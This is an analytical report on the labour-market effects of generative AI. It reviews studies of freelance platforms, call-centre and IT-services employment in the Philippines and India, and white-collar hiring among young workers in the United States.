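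Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, tested whether AI narrows performance gaps in a broader population. They asked 1,041 British adults to improve a rude email, judge two essays on universal basic income, and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Those encouraged to use it worked faster and scored between 0.4 and 1.4 points higher on a five-point scale.

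In most cases, ChatGPT narrowed the gaps between people in the same occupation. It did not narrow the gaps between occupations or between people with more and less education, and it widened the gap between younger and older workers. Baldwin's argument depends only on the narrowing within occupations, because a copywriter in Johannesburg competes mainly with other copywriters. But these results give little reason to think that a call-centre agent with ChatGPT will catch up with a management consultant.

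### Freelance work after ChatGPT

Freelance platforms should show the effects of AI early, because contracts are short and clients can simply stop hiring. Several studies compare changes in demand for work exposed to AI, such as writing, with changes for less exposed work over the same months. This removes the effect of anything that changed demand for all freelancers equally.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT came out, writers, editors and proofreaders lost 2% of their monthly jobs and 5.2% of their earnings relative to freelancers in less affected occupations. Designers and artists had almost identical losses after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. The average freelancer earned about $200 a month on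 the platform, so a 5.2% loss is roughly $10. Good reviews and high past earnings didn't protect freelancers, and there were signs that the best of them lost more than the rest.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) counted job posts and found a much larger effect. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21% compared with posts for jobs that need more manual skill. The Decoder reported that the study covered 1.4 million posts and that the fall was about 30% for writing and 21% for software and web development. Demirci and colleagues also found a 17% fall in posts for image creation after image generators came out.

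The gap between the 2% and 21% falls may partly reflect how Hui and colleagues measured the smaller one. They counted jobs per freelancer, and only for people whose profiles were still active in April 2023. If some freelancers leave when work becomes scarce, jobs per remaining freelancer fall by less than total jobs. The study's comparison group of less affected occupations may also have lost some work to AI, which would make the measured effect smaller.

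Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, found that both job posts and the supply of freelancers fell in the fields most exposed to ChatGPT, but posts fell further, so more people bid for each job. Some freelancers used ChatGPT to move into programming, where the average job paid $345, compared with $239 elsewhere. Competition grew especially fast there because AI was also reducing demand for programmers. More skilled freelancers were more likely to move, and those who did earned more as a result.

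Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) divided job posts into 116 groups by skill in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, the source of the earlier figure that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%. They found that total demand rose after ChatGPT's release, with all the growth in skills that AI complemented or didn't affect. Demand for machine-learning programmers rose by 24%, and demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled. Demand fell most for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Even in the fields that AI complemented, clients wanted fewer novices, so a translator who had lost work couldn't easily start again as a beginner in one of them.

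Upwork gives a more optimistic account of the market. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported the company's finding that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work while creating demand for AI-related jobs. This finding fits the independent studies. Upwork (2026) also said that freelancers doing AI work earned 34% more an hour than those who didn't, but this doesn't show that learning to use AI raises anyone's pay, because people who can build AI systems probably already charged more than typists.

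### What three cents of AI replaced

Studies of freelance platforms can show that demand fell, but not what clients bought instead. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used payment records from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. The sample included only firms that had paid freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022.

The share of these firms' total spending that went to marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

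Stevens then compared firms by how much they had relied on marketplaces before ChatGPT. In the group that had relied on them most, AI spending rose by only $0.03 for each $1 fall in marketplace spending. In the next group, it rose by $0.30. Stevens thinks the true rate is probably between the two, which would still mean a large saving.

But the ratio only compares two changes in spending. It doesn't measure the price of getting the same work from AI. Suppose a firm finishes its website, stops paying a freelance developer $1,000 a month, and starts paying $30 a month for its sales team to use ChatGPT. Its ratio would be $0.03, even though AI had replaced nobody. A very low ratio could therefore mean either that AI is extremely cheap or that it explains little of the fall in freelance spending.

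The totals for the whole sample give a very different ratio. Marketplaces' share fell by 0.52 percentage points while AI's rose by 2.85, so spending on AI rose by about $5.50 for each $1 cut from spending on freelancers. Most of the extra AI spending presumably paid for things that freelancers had never done. Because the ratio can be $0.03, $0.30 or $5.50, it is a poor guide to what it costs to replace a person.

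The ratio also leaves out staff time. In the earlier cost example, a firm that replaced the remote worker with AI would save $22.50 in wages and spend $2 on AI, or about $0.09 for each dollar saved. But with coordination, mistakes and local checking included, its total cost would fall only from $31.50 to $18.70. Stevens also excludes AI from Google and Microsoft because it was hard to separate from their other products.

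Some of the fall in marketplace spending would probably have happened anyway. Stevens selected firms that were hiring freelancers in early 2022, and any group of current customers tends to shrink as projects end. The firms that relied most on marketplaces had also spent significantly more on them in late 2021, so their spending was already falling before ChatGPT. But the later fall was much larger and lasted longer, and the same firms adopted AI earlier and spent relatively more on it. This is reasonable evidence that AI replaced some freelance work, although the data don't show whether the freelancers lived in the United States or abroad.

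### Cheaper freelancers and a smaller market

The most recent data support part of each prediction. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) covers 2.26 million Upwork contracts up to March 2026, held by 49,610 freelancers who had all worked in 2022. After ChatGPT's release, the number of contracts in translation, the most exposed field, fell by about 7% compared with fields that AI didn't affect. In the last year of the data, the fall was almost 10%.

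Those figures apply to the extreme case. Accounting's exposure score is a quarter of translation's, and the estimate assumes that losses rise linearly with exposure, so it implies a fall of only about 2.5% for accountants in that last year.

Siddiq and Zhang also investigated how clients choose among freelancers. They built a model that used each freelancer's hourly rate, self-description, education and experience, and reputation on the platform to predict how many contracts they would get, then measured how much each factor contributed to the predictions. In exposed fields, price mattered more after ChatGPT's release, while the other factors mattered less. The decline in the other factors is partly automatic, because the method requires the contributions to add up to the overall fall in demand, so the rise for price is more informative.

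Demand moved away from expensive freelancers. If clients had given more weight to a higher price as a sign of quality, it should have moved towards them. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, the shift was too small to distinguish from zero. By the last year, however, the advantage in demand of higher-priced freelancers over cheaper ones had shrunk by about 8% more in the most exposed field than in unexposed ones. Freelancers with strong profiles also lost some of their advantage.

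This is what we would expect from Baldwin's argument. If AI makes a cheap freelancer's work nearly as good as an expensive one's, clients have less reason to pay for a degree or a long list of reviews. But Siddiq and Zhang did not compare countries, and freelancers with low hourly rates don't always live in low-wage countries. Their sample also leaves out anyone who had closed their account by March 2026 or who started after 2022. Cheaper freelancers were gaining on expensive ones, but the market was shrinking for both.

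### Where the contracts disappeared

Poorer countries would bear most of the lost work even if AI affected every freelancer equally. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) reports that most employers on Freelancer.com are in richer countries and most freelancers are in poorer ones. In 2019, 28% of the site's freelancers were from India.

In *Automation without Borders*, Betai and Chen (2026) tested whether AI affected freelancers in developing and developed countries equally, using a large platform on which 91% of transactions cross a border. They had a GPT model rate how well AI could perform each of more than 2,700 skills, 100 times each, and compared hiring in more and less exposed skills from January 2022 to December 2024. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in a skill with average exposure fell by 34% for freelancers in developing countries, but the study found no effect for those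 in developed countries.

The paper puts the fall in the value of developing countries' contracts at 43% in one passage and 53% in another. Its regression result converts to a fall of about 41%, so 43% is probably closer.

The 34% figure is relative to a hypothetical skill that AI can't perform at all. Few real skills are close to that, and the lowest scores went to unusual ones such as organising flash mobs. A more informative comparison is between proofreading, which scored about 9 out of 10, and a skill that scored 5. The estimate implies that contracts fell by about 22% more in proofreading than in the other skill.

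This is the best evidence so far against Baldwin's prediction. In skills exposed to AI, foreign freelancers' contracts did much worse than those of freelancers in rich countries. They should have held up better if AI had mainly made foreign freelancers better substitutes for domestic ones. The result doesn't fit easily with the small gains Cao and Li found for non-native speakers, although their data stopped in October 2023, when AI had had less time to replace anyone.

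The comparison calls for caution because most of the platform's freelancers live in developing countries, so a modest fall elsewhere would be harder to detect. Freelancers in rich countries may also do harder work under the same label, since "writing" could mean a product description or an annual report. In that case, AI would be replacing simple tasks everywhere, and freelancers in poorer countries would lose more work because they do more of these tasks.

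The rest of Betai and Chen's results suggest this is at least part of the explanation. Clients who kept hiring placed fewer contracts but paid more for each, and projects became more complex. Freelancers who stayed on the platform got 37% fewer jobs, but their average contract was worth 41% more. Together, these changes would reduce their income by about 11%, although Betai and Chen found no statistically significant change in it. But the number of active freelancers in developing countries fell by 35%, and the top 1%'s share of jobs and earnings rose by 17 to 20 percentage points.

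A few people abroad did well, but far more lost work. This pattern looks more like Ide and Talamas's prediction for basic AI, in which poorer countries export less routine work and more problem-solving, than like Baldwin's "global tidal wave of talent".

Baldwin could still be right, given the timing of the evidence. Betai and Chen's data end in December 2024, while the shift towards cheaper freelancers in Siddiq and Zhang's data becomes clear only from April 2025. Poorer countries may have lost the simple tasks first and then started to win more of the remaining work. Alternatively, the two studies may differ because they cover different platforms or because cheap freelancers in rich countries gained the most. Comparing countries using data from 2025 and 2026 would help distinguish between these explanations.

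A falling number of freelancers in one country is much weaker evidence that AI is replacing them. Repeople's *Serbian Freelancers on Upwork* (2026) links the decline in active Serbian freelancers to AI, changes to the platform's fees and visibility rules, global competition, an oversupply of freelancers, and Serbia's taxes and regulations. Freelancers there could be losing work to AI, to cheaper people elsewhere, or to both.

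### When AI only lowers the price

AI can also reduce what freelancers earn without taking their jobs. Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh in mid-2025 for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. Twenty-one said they used AI in their own work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 said both.

One freelancer described clients who offered less and explained, "I can do this with AI, too." The clients didn't have to try using AI, because the freelancer couldn't be sure they were bluffing. Another freelancer said local designers had informally agreed never to charge less than $5 for a logo. By the time of the interview, people were charging between $1 and $3. He blamed the lower prices first on inexperienced newcomers, and only then on AI and design websites such as Canva.

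Hasan calls the resulting problem an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up with the others, but once they all work faster, clients expect to pay less. Suppose a task takes two hours and pays $20, so the freelancer earns $10 an hour. If AI cuts the time to one hour and the price stays the same, her hourly pay doubles. If competition pushes the price down to $8, she earns $8 an hour, less than before she used AI.

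These interviews can't show how common the problem is. Hasan found most participants through personal contacts and Facebook groups, 25 of the 30 were students, and only three described direct pressure on prices. None of them thought that their own use of AI had lowered what they could charge. But the account fits Siddiq and Zhang's finding that price now matters more to clients, and it describes a loss that would not appear in a count of contracts.

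Some clients now use AI to do the first part of a project themselves. A web developer told Hasan that clients often built 60% to 70% of a piece of software with AI, got stuck, and then needed a fairly senior developer to finish it. These clients still hire a person, but for fewer hours and for the hardest part of the job. Freelancers can therefore lose paid work even though AI scores low on the Remote Labor Index.

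That arrangement favours people who already have experience. Of the 16 freelancers who said AI was replacing work, 11 thought it would mostly affect others, such as beginners, people doing basic tasks or people in other fields. They may be right for now, but beginners used to learn the trade and collect their first reviews by doing those basic tasks. A student in Dhaka who can use AI as well as anyone in Chicago still needs a first client, and clients can now do for themselves the jobs that are easiest to win.

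## Jobs in call centres and IT services in India and the Philippines

Outsourcing companies in India and the Philippines employ millions of people, many doing work that earlier offshoring moved out of rich countries. The companies' contracts often last for years, so AI should affect them more slowly than it affected freelancers. By late 2026, call-centre employment was falling worldwide but still growing in the Philippines, and most of India's largest IT companies were hiring again even though clients were paying them less for the same work.

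### A global decline in call-centre jobs

In October 2026, the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall. The decline from the peak averages only about 2% a year over about two and a half years, but call centres had kept growing even through the pandemic.

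Revelio estimates headcounts largely from online professional profiles and adjusts for workers who are less likely to have one. The direction of such a long decline is probably right, but its size is less certain because call-centre agents are less likely than programmers to keep a profile. People who lose a job may also leave it on their profile for months, which would make the decline look smaller than it is.

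The decline started in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. The timing alone is weak evidence that AI was responsible, but Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office and administrative work in the same middle-income countries. Employment in the two grew together before ChatGPT. Afterwards, it stalled or shrank in call centres but kept growing in other white-collar work. A general slump in office hiring can't explain the difference, though something else specific to call centres still could.

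In the middle-income countries, only 10.8% of people who left call centres for other jobs went into technical support, customer success (helping clients get more out of a product), or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These figures cover everyone who moved, including people who resigned, so they don't measure what happens specifically to people who lose their jobs to AI.

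High staff turnover makes it especially easy for call centres to shrink without dismissing anyone. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, puts annual turnover in US centres at 30% to 45%. If 30 of a centre's 100 agents leave in a year and it replaces only ten, its staff shrinks by a fifth.

### Growth in the Philippines

The number of full-time staff in Philippine contact centres and related services rose from 1.62 million in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025, according to the Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines, the contact-centre trade body (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). The association's president said the growth countered the notion that AI displaces workers.

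The association has an interest in reassuring clients and recruits. Besides call centre workers, its count includes people who do accounting, human resources work and content moderation for foreign companies, so some of the 60,000 new jobs may be in the other white-collar work that Revelio found was still growing. The association also compared 2025 with 2024, while Revelio measured the change from a peak in 2023 to mid-2026.

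Even if all 60,000 were call-centre jobs, both reports could be true. A support centre's staffing depends on how many calls need a person and how long each one takes. Suppose a company gets 10,000 calls a day, and each agent spends five hours a day on the phone:

| Hypothetical support centre | Calls that need a person | Minutes per call | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 6 | 200 |
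| AI resolves 30% of calls | 7,000 | 7 | 163 |
| AI also helps agents resolve 15% more calls an hour | 7,000 | 6.1 | 142 |

In the second row, the average call agents take gets longer because AI handles the easy ones. By the third row, the company needs 29% fewer agents. If it started with 100 in Ohio and 100 in Manila and now does all the work in Manila, Ohio loses 100 jobs and Manila gains 42. Total employment falls, but the Philippine trade body correctly reports growth because the losses are all in a rich country.

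US figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it. According to Contact Center Pipeline, the official number of American customer service representatives fell from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 by April 2026, and a consultancy quoted there thinks the true decline was larger. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Customer Service Representatives*, counted 2,814,000 in 2024 and projected a loss of 153,700 by 2034. If these counts are comparable, about 40% of the projected ten-year loss happened in the first two years. The counts don't show whether the work moved offshore or was automated.

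So far, call centre workers in rich countries have mostly lost their jobs before offshore workers, as Baldwin would expect. The argument that AI ends wage arbitrage implies the opposite order. But as with freelancers, offshore workers can offset automation by winning a larger share of the work only while rich countries have work left to lose. The US may still have a lot, since it has 2.75 million customer service representatives, although many of them work in shops, banks and offices rather than call centres.

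### What AI does for the people who answer

The 15% in the table comes from *Generative AI at Work*, an early study by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It covered 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who gave technical support by text chat to American small businesses. AI software followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. The company introduced the software in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with others who were still waiting.

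Agents with the software resolved 15% more issues an hour (14% in an earlier version of the paper). Newer and less skilled agents improved most, while the best ones got slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. Agents with two months' experience who used the software did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the software used a model from before ChatGPT and couldn't handle a chat alone. The study also measured how much each agent did, not how many agents the company employed. If the number of issues had stayed the same, a 15% rise in the issues each agent resolved per hour would have reduced the number of agents needed by 13%. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan notes that lower costs could instead win Philippine firms more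 business, but perhaps not enough to fill the time their workers save.

Demand may not grow much, because people don't phone their bank more often when calls become cheaper to answer. The forum post *where will call center workers go* describes "a lump of calls to answer" and gives the cost of a call as $2 to $10 with a person and pennies with AI. At $5 a call for a person and 10 cents for AI, the average cost falls to $3.60 if AI tries every call first and resolves 30% of them.

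Outsourcing companies expect savings of this size. According to Revelio Labs, the chief executive of TaskUs said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. To save that much at the prices in the example, AI would have to resolve 27% to 52% of calls, or more if the calls left for people take longer.

### Accents, languages and a wider pool of workers

AI can also change which country gets the calls. The Californian company Sanas sells software that makes offshore agents sound more American. Its co-founder says that it has helped create thousands of jobs in India, which lost its lead in call centres to the Philippines partly because of concerns about accents, according to eSkill's *AI is overtaking contact centers. What's left for human agents?* The claim is plausible, though the co-founder has a commercial interest in making it. It would also hurt the Philippines,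 because a Filipino agent's familiar accent is worth less to clients if software can give any agent one.

Translation could widen the pool of workers much further. Earlier research by Brynjolfsson, cited in Fortune, found that translating eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that AI may now be doing for labour what translation did for those goods, much as Baldwin expects. But the same technology lets chatbots speak languages such as German, so workers who can serve more countries won't necessarily get more work.

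### Replacing agents and hiring them back

Klarna is the best-known company to have replaced agents with AI and then started hiring people again. Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry* reports that Klarna replaced 700 support staff with AI, with mixed results. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive told Bloomberg that focusing on cost had lowered quality, and that the company was recruiting again so customers could always reach a human.

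Klarna only partly changed course. It kept its AI assistant, and the new recruits worked remotely on flexible terms, so the old jobs did not simply return. The case is evidence that customers notice bad automated service, but it is weaker evidence about current models, which are much better than the one Klarna introduced in early 2024.

Companies can also give agents different work instead of replacing them. In a Gartner survey that eSkill cites, 85% of customer service leaders said they were expanding agents' responsibilities as AI reduced the number of contacts. Whether these jobs last depends on how much of the harder work AI can eventually do.

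### Slower growth and lower targets

Employment in the Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes IT services as well as call centres, is growing more slowly than it was. It rose by 8.2% in 2023, according to *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026), and by 3.7% in 2025, to 1.89 million. Ayeng reports a forecast of about 2.6% for 2026. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes overseas call-centre employment as "still skyrocketing", which is hard to reconcile with these rates.

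In July 2026, the industry's main trade body, IBPAP, abandoned its target of 2.5 million workers by 2028. It replaced the target with a range, which Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) breaks down into two scenarios:

| | 2025 | 2028, slower growth | 2028, faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40.3 billion | $43.3 billion | $50.5 billion |
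| Workers | 1.89 million | 1.85 million | 2.14 million |
| Revenue per worker | $21,300 | $23,400 | $23,600 |

The old target was probably too ambitious regardless of AI, so the cut is not clear evidence of harm from AI. According to The Straits Times, reaching 2.5 million would have required growth of about 9.6% a year, while the best case in the new range requires about 4%, close to the actual rate in 2025.

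In the last row of the table, revenue per worker rises by about 10% in both scenarios, so the difference between losing 40,000 jobs and gaining 250,000 depends almost entirely on how much clients buy. IBPAP's chief executive, Jack Madrid, said the industry would now measure success by the value each worker creates instead of by headcount (Quiambao, 2026, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*). But 10% over three years is about 3% a year, and ordinary inflation could account for much of that. Either IBPAP expects AI to make workers only slightly more productive, or it expects clients to take most of the gain through lower prices. TaskUs's chief executive has in mind cost cuts of 25% to 50%. If AI cut the labour needed by a similar proportion, employment could fall well below the bottom of the range.

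Headcounts may also understate job losses. Philippine law lets employers put workers on "floating status", which suspends them without pay for up to six months without ending their employment. Ammachchi reports allegations that the American company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 call-centre employees, some of whom blamed the loss of a contract with Verizon. About 400 employees of the Indian company Wipro in Cebu were in the same position. These numbers are small compared with 60,000 new jobs, but Philippine companies rarely announce layoffs, so there may be many more cases. A lost contract may also have nothing to do with AI. Other companies are expanding. Concentrix, for example, plans a site in Quezon City with 4,000 jobs.

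American politics could also slow hiring. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would reward companies for keeping call-centre jobs in the US and require them to give callers a clear way to reach a person. The Straits Times suggests that clients may postpone expansion in the Philippines before any such rule takes effect. Researchers could easily mistake the resulting slowdown in hiring for an effect of AI.

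Estimates from more neutral bodies are less specific. The International Labour Organization concluded in a June 2026 review, cited by The Straits Times, that large-scale displacement was still limited, although AI was changing how people organise work. The review does not give separate findings for outsourcing in the Philippines or India. According to an ILO working paper cited by Revelio Labs, the few highly exposed jobs in lower-income countries are often the entry-level ones through which women and young people reach steady work. Growth in total employment would not show whether these entry-level jobs were becoming scarcer.

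### Hiring at India's largest IT companies

India's IT services companies mostly build, test and maintain software for foreign clients. The five largest are Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra. Between April and September 2026, they added 16,055 employees, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026).

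The comparison makes 2026 look better than it was, because TCS laid off nearly 20,000 people the year before. TCS also accounts for most of the recovery. It added 13,537 people over the six months, for a total of 598,056 (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*). Infosys grew by 4,480 employees in the September quarter but had only 551 more than a year earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%*). HCLTech's headcount reached a record 230,339, about 1.6% more than a year before (Prokerala, 2026, *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters*), while Wipro's fell.

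Most of the new employees were recent graduates. Subtracting them from each company's growth shows what happened to the rest of its staff:

| April to September 2026 | Graduates who joined | Net change in staff | Implied change in other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | about 24,000 | +13,500 | −10,500 |
| Infosys | 8,000 | about +4,500 | −3,500 |
| HCLTech | about 7,200 | +3,200 | −4,000 |

These three companies therefore had about 18,000 fewer employees who weren't new graduates. Some of this decline is normal, because each company loses more than one in ten of its employees every year, and a company that recruits mainly from universities will always replace some experienced staff with beginners.

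Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that companies were laying off more people than they replaced, especially workers with five to 12 years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and basic technical support. She said AI was reducing the need for this routine work. Hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering was growing by about 16% a year, but people who lost the older jobs often lacked the skills for the new ones.

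If Sharma is right, experience protects Indian IT workers less than we might expect. Beginners are cheaper and can learn to work with AI from the start, while someone with ten years of manual testing has a higher salary and a skill that clients no longer want to pay for. But her company earns money by placing workers with scarce skills, so she has some interest in stressing the shortage.

Mathrubhumi's *Indian IT Headcount Falls 3% in 2026* (2026) reports a gloomier figure from another staffing company, Xpheno, which found that headcount at Indian IT companies had fallen by 3% in 2026. This doesn't match the companies' own published counts, perhaps because Xpheno counted only some kinds of staff. The published counts are a better guide to total employment, but they don't show which jobs are disappearing.

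### Lower prices for the same work

AI has affected prices more clearly than headcount. Suppose a client pays $30 an hour for 1,000 hours of software maintenance, and AI cuts the work to 800 hours. If the supplier charges by the hour, its revenue falls from $30,000 to $24,000. If it charges a set fee for keeping the system running, it keeps the saving until the client asks for a lower fee. Suppliers therefore have a good reason to change how they charge. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026), a Reuters report, describes clients demanding steep price cuts while the largest companies increasingly tie fees to results instead of hours.

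The broker Nomura expects AI-related price cuts to reduce Indian IT companies' revenue by 3% to 4% in the year to March 2027, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). An analyst quoted by Business Standard put the industry's revenue growth at 2% to 4%. These estimates suggest revenue would be growing about twice as fast without the price cuts, assuming the lower prices didn't win any extra work.

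AI isn't the only cause of slow growth. In Prokerala's *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026), the ratings agency Crisil also blames weak client spending and uncertainty in the US and Europe. It describes a slowdown that has lasted four years, which means it began when ChatGPT had barely come out. *IT Sector Growth Muted in Q2FY27* (2026) reported that analysts at the broker Kotak expected mid-sized companies to grow faster than the largest ones, which bear most of the price cuts. A company with few old contracts has little revenue to lose when clients renegotiate, and can use low prices to take work from larger rivals. Jobs lost at the top five may therefore move to other companies in India.

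Profits have held up better than revenue growth. TCS kept an operating margin of 24% in the September quarter, and Infosys kept a margin of 21%. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, attributed these margins partly to AI making staff more productive. This suggests that the firms have not yet passed all of the savings on to clients.

### Whether revenue still depends on headcount

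The Indian trade body Nasscom says revenue growth is "decoupling" from headcount growth. Its November 2026 report, described in Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026), also says that call centres face structural pressure and that AI is narrowing India's advantage in labour costs. Nasscom expects 12 to 18 months of moderate growth while companies adjust. In June, it had said that AI would strengthen the industry's role, according to *AI to Boost India's IT Sector, Says Nasscom* (2026). The November warning deserves more weight because a trade body has little reason to exaggerate its members' problems.

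The latest results don't yet show the decoupling of revenue from headcount, however. In the September quarter, headcount grew slightly faster than revenue at TCS (about 0.7% against 0.5%), Infosys (about 1.4% against 1.2%) and HCLTech (about 2.9% against 2.3%). The revenue figures are adjusted for exchange rates and come from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026).

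One quarter is too short a period to draw a conclusion from, especially when thousands of graduates had just joined. TCS told analysts that it had hired ahead of demand and had more staff waiting for projects. Falling prices also hide rising productivity. If each worker does 5% more but the price of the work falls by 5%, revenue per worker barely changes. Labour's share of the work could therefore be shrinking even when revenue per worker is steady.

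Longer-term forecasts depend on how much more software clients buy as it gets cheaper. The broker CLSA thinks additional AI-related work could outweigh the lost revenue by the year to March 2030, according to webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026). Nasscom also expects small businesses to commission software they couldn't afford before, and large ones to modernise old systems. Such growth is more plausible for software than for call centres.

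Some of the work these companies lose may also stay in India. Nasscom says that AI is prompting some clients to take work back in-house. If a client moves work from Infosys to its own global capability centre in Hyderabad, Infosys needs fewer engineers, but the total number of engineering jobs in the city may not fall.

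## White-collar employment in rich countries since 2022

Baldwin expected the upheaval to hit office workers in rich countries, so employment there is the most direct test of his 2019 claim. Four years after ChatGPT's release, the US and Denmark, where economists have some of the most detailed data, haven't lost white-collar jobs on anything like the scale he feared. But employers have been hiring fewer young people into the jobs most exposed to AI, and economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

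### The 1.5 million missing jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimated that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had followed its 2005–2019 trend. The US had about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with about 33.4 million on that trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

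The 1.5 million figure includes an actual fall of 700,000 jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs that were never created, so their number depends on how much growth we assume would have occurred.

| If white-collar employment had... | Expected jobs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| stayed at its April 2023 level | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |
| followed its 2005–2019 path | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| grown as fast as other employment since April 2023 | about 33.8 million | about 1.9 million |

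The last row assumes total US employment of roughly 160 million.

Lowering the assumed growth rate by just two thirds of a percentage point a year would eliminate the shortfall, because over the about seven years since 2019 it would reduce the expected number to 31.9 million. An ageing workforce could account for some of that slower growth. But the years from 2005 to 2019 include a deep recession, and a trend that started after it would probably be steeper and make the shortfall larger.

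The two organisations concluded that the gap arose because firms hired fewer workers, rather than because they laid people off. They cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might explain part of it. Their job-advert data point more specifically to AI, though the effect is small. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the wider economy it had barely changed. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20% of adverts, their share would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%.

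### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of an effect uses data from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time US employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using Eloundou and colleagues' scores, and compared workers of the same age across the groups.

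| ADP sample, November 2022 to June 2026 | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

Employment of young people in exposed jobs fell by 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. If it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs, it would have grown by 10%, so it ended 19% lower than it would have been. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

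The gap among young workers has widened to 19%, from 15% in the July 2025 data when calculated the same way. Earlier versions of the study highlighted figures of 13% and 16%, but those came from a model that adjusted for events at each firm, so they aren't comparable with the 19%.

Total employment can grow despite a gap this large because the gap affects few people. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. The missing jobs therefore amount to at most about 1.2% of all employment in the sample.

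Like the Burning Glass Institute, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the gap to hiring. After 2022, young people became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Base pay barely differed with exposure, though the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the highly exposed professions.

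The strongest sign that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate occupations in which people mostly delegate tasks to Claude from those in which they mostly work with it. For each standard deviation increase in delegation, young people's employment grew about ten percentage points less. Collaborative use had no such association for young workers, and it went with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. A general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

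Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from books but complements knowledge learned from experience. A newly qualified accountant may know the depreciation rules as well as anyone, but not which clients regularly send wrong figures. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. After the researchers accounted for education, occupations that depend on experience still had faster employment growth for older workers, while the pattern for book knowledge was no longer statistically significant.

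### What happens outside the payroll data

The sample of ADP clients contains too many large firms and too few shops and restaurants to represent employers in general, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. In the ADP data, young people's employment between 2022 and 2024 grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, the difference was only two points, too small to distinguish from zero.

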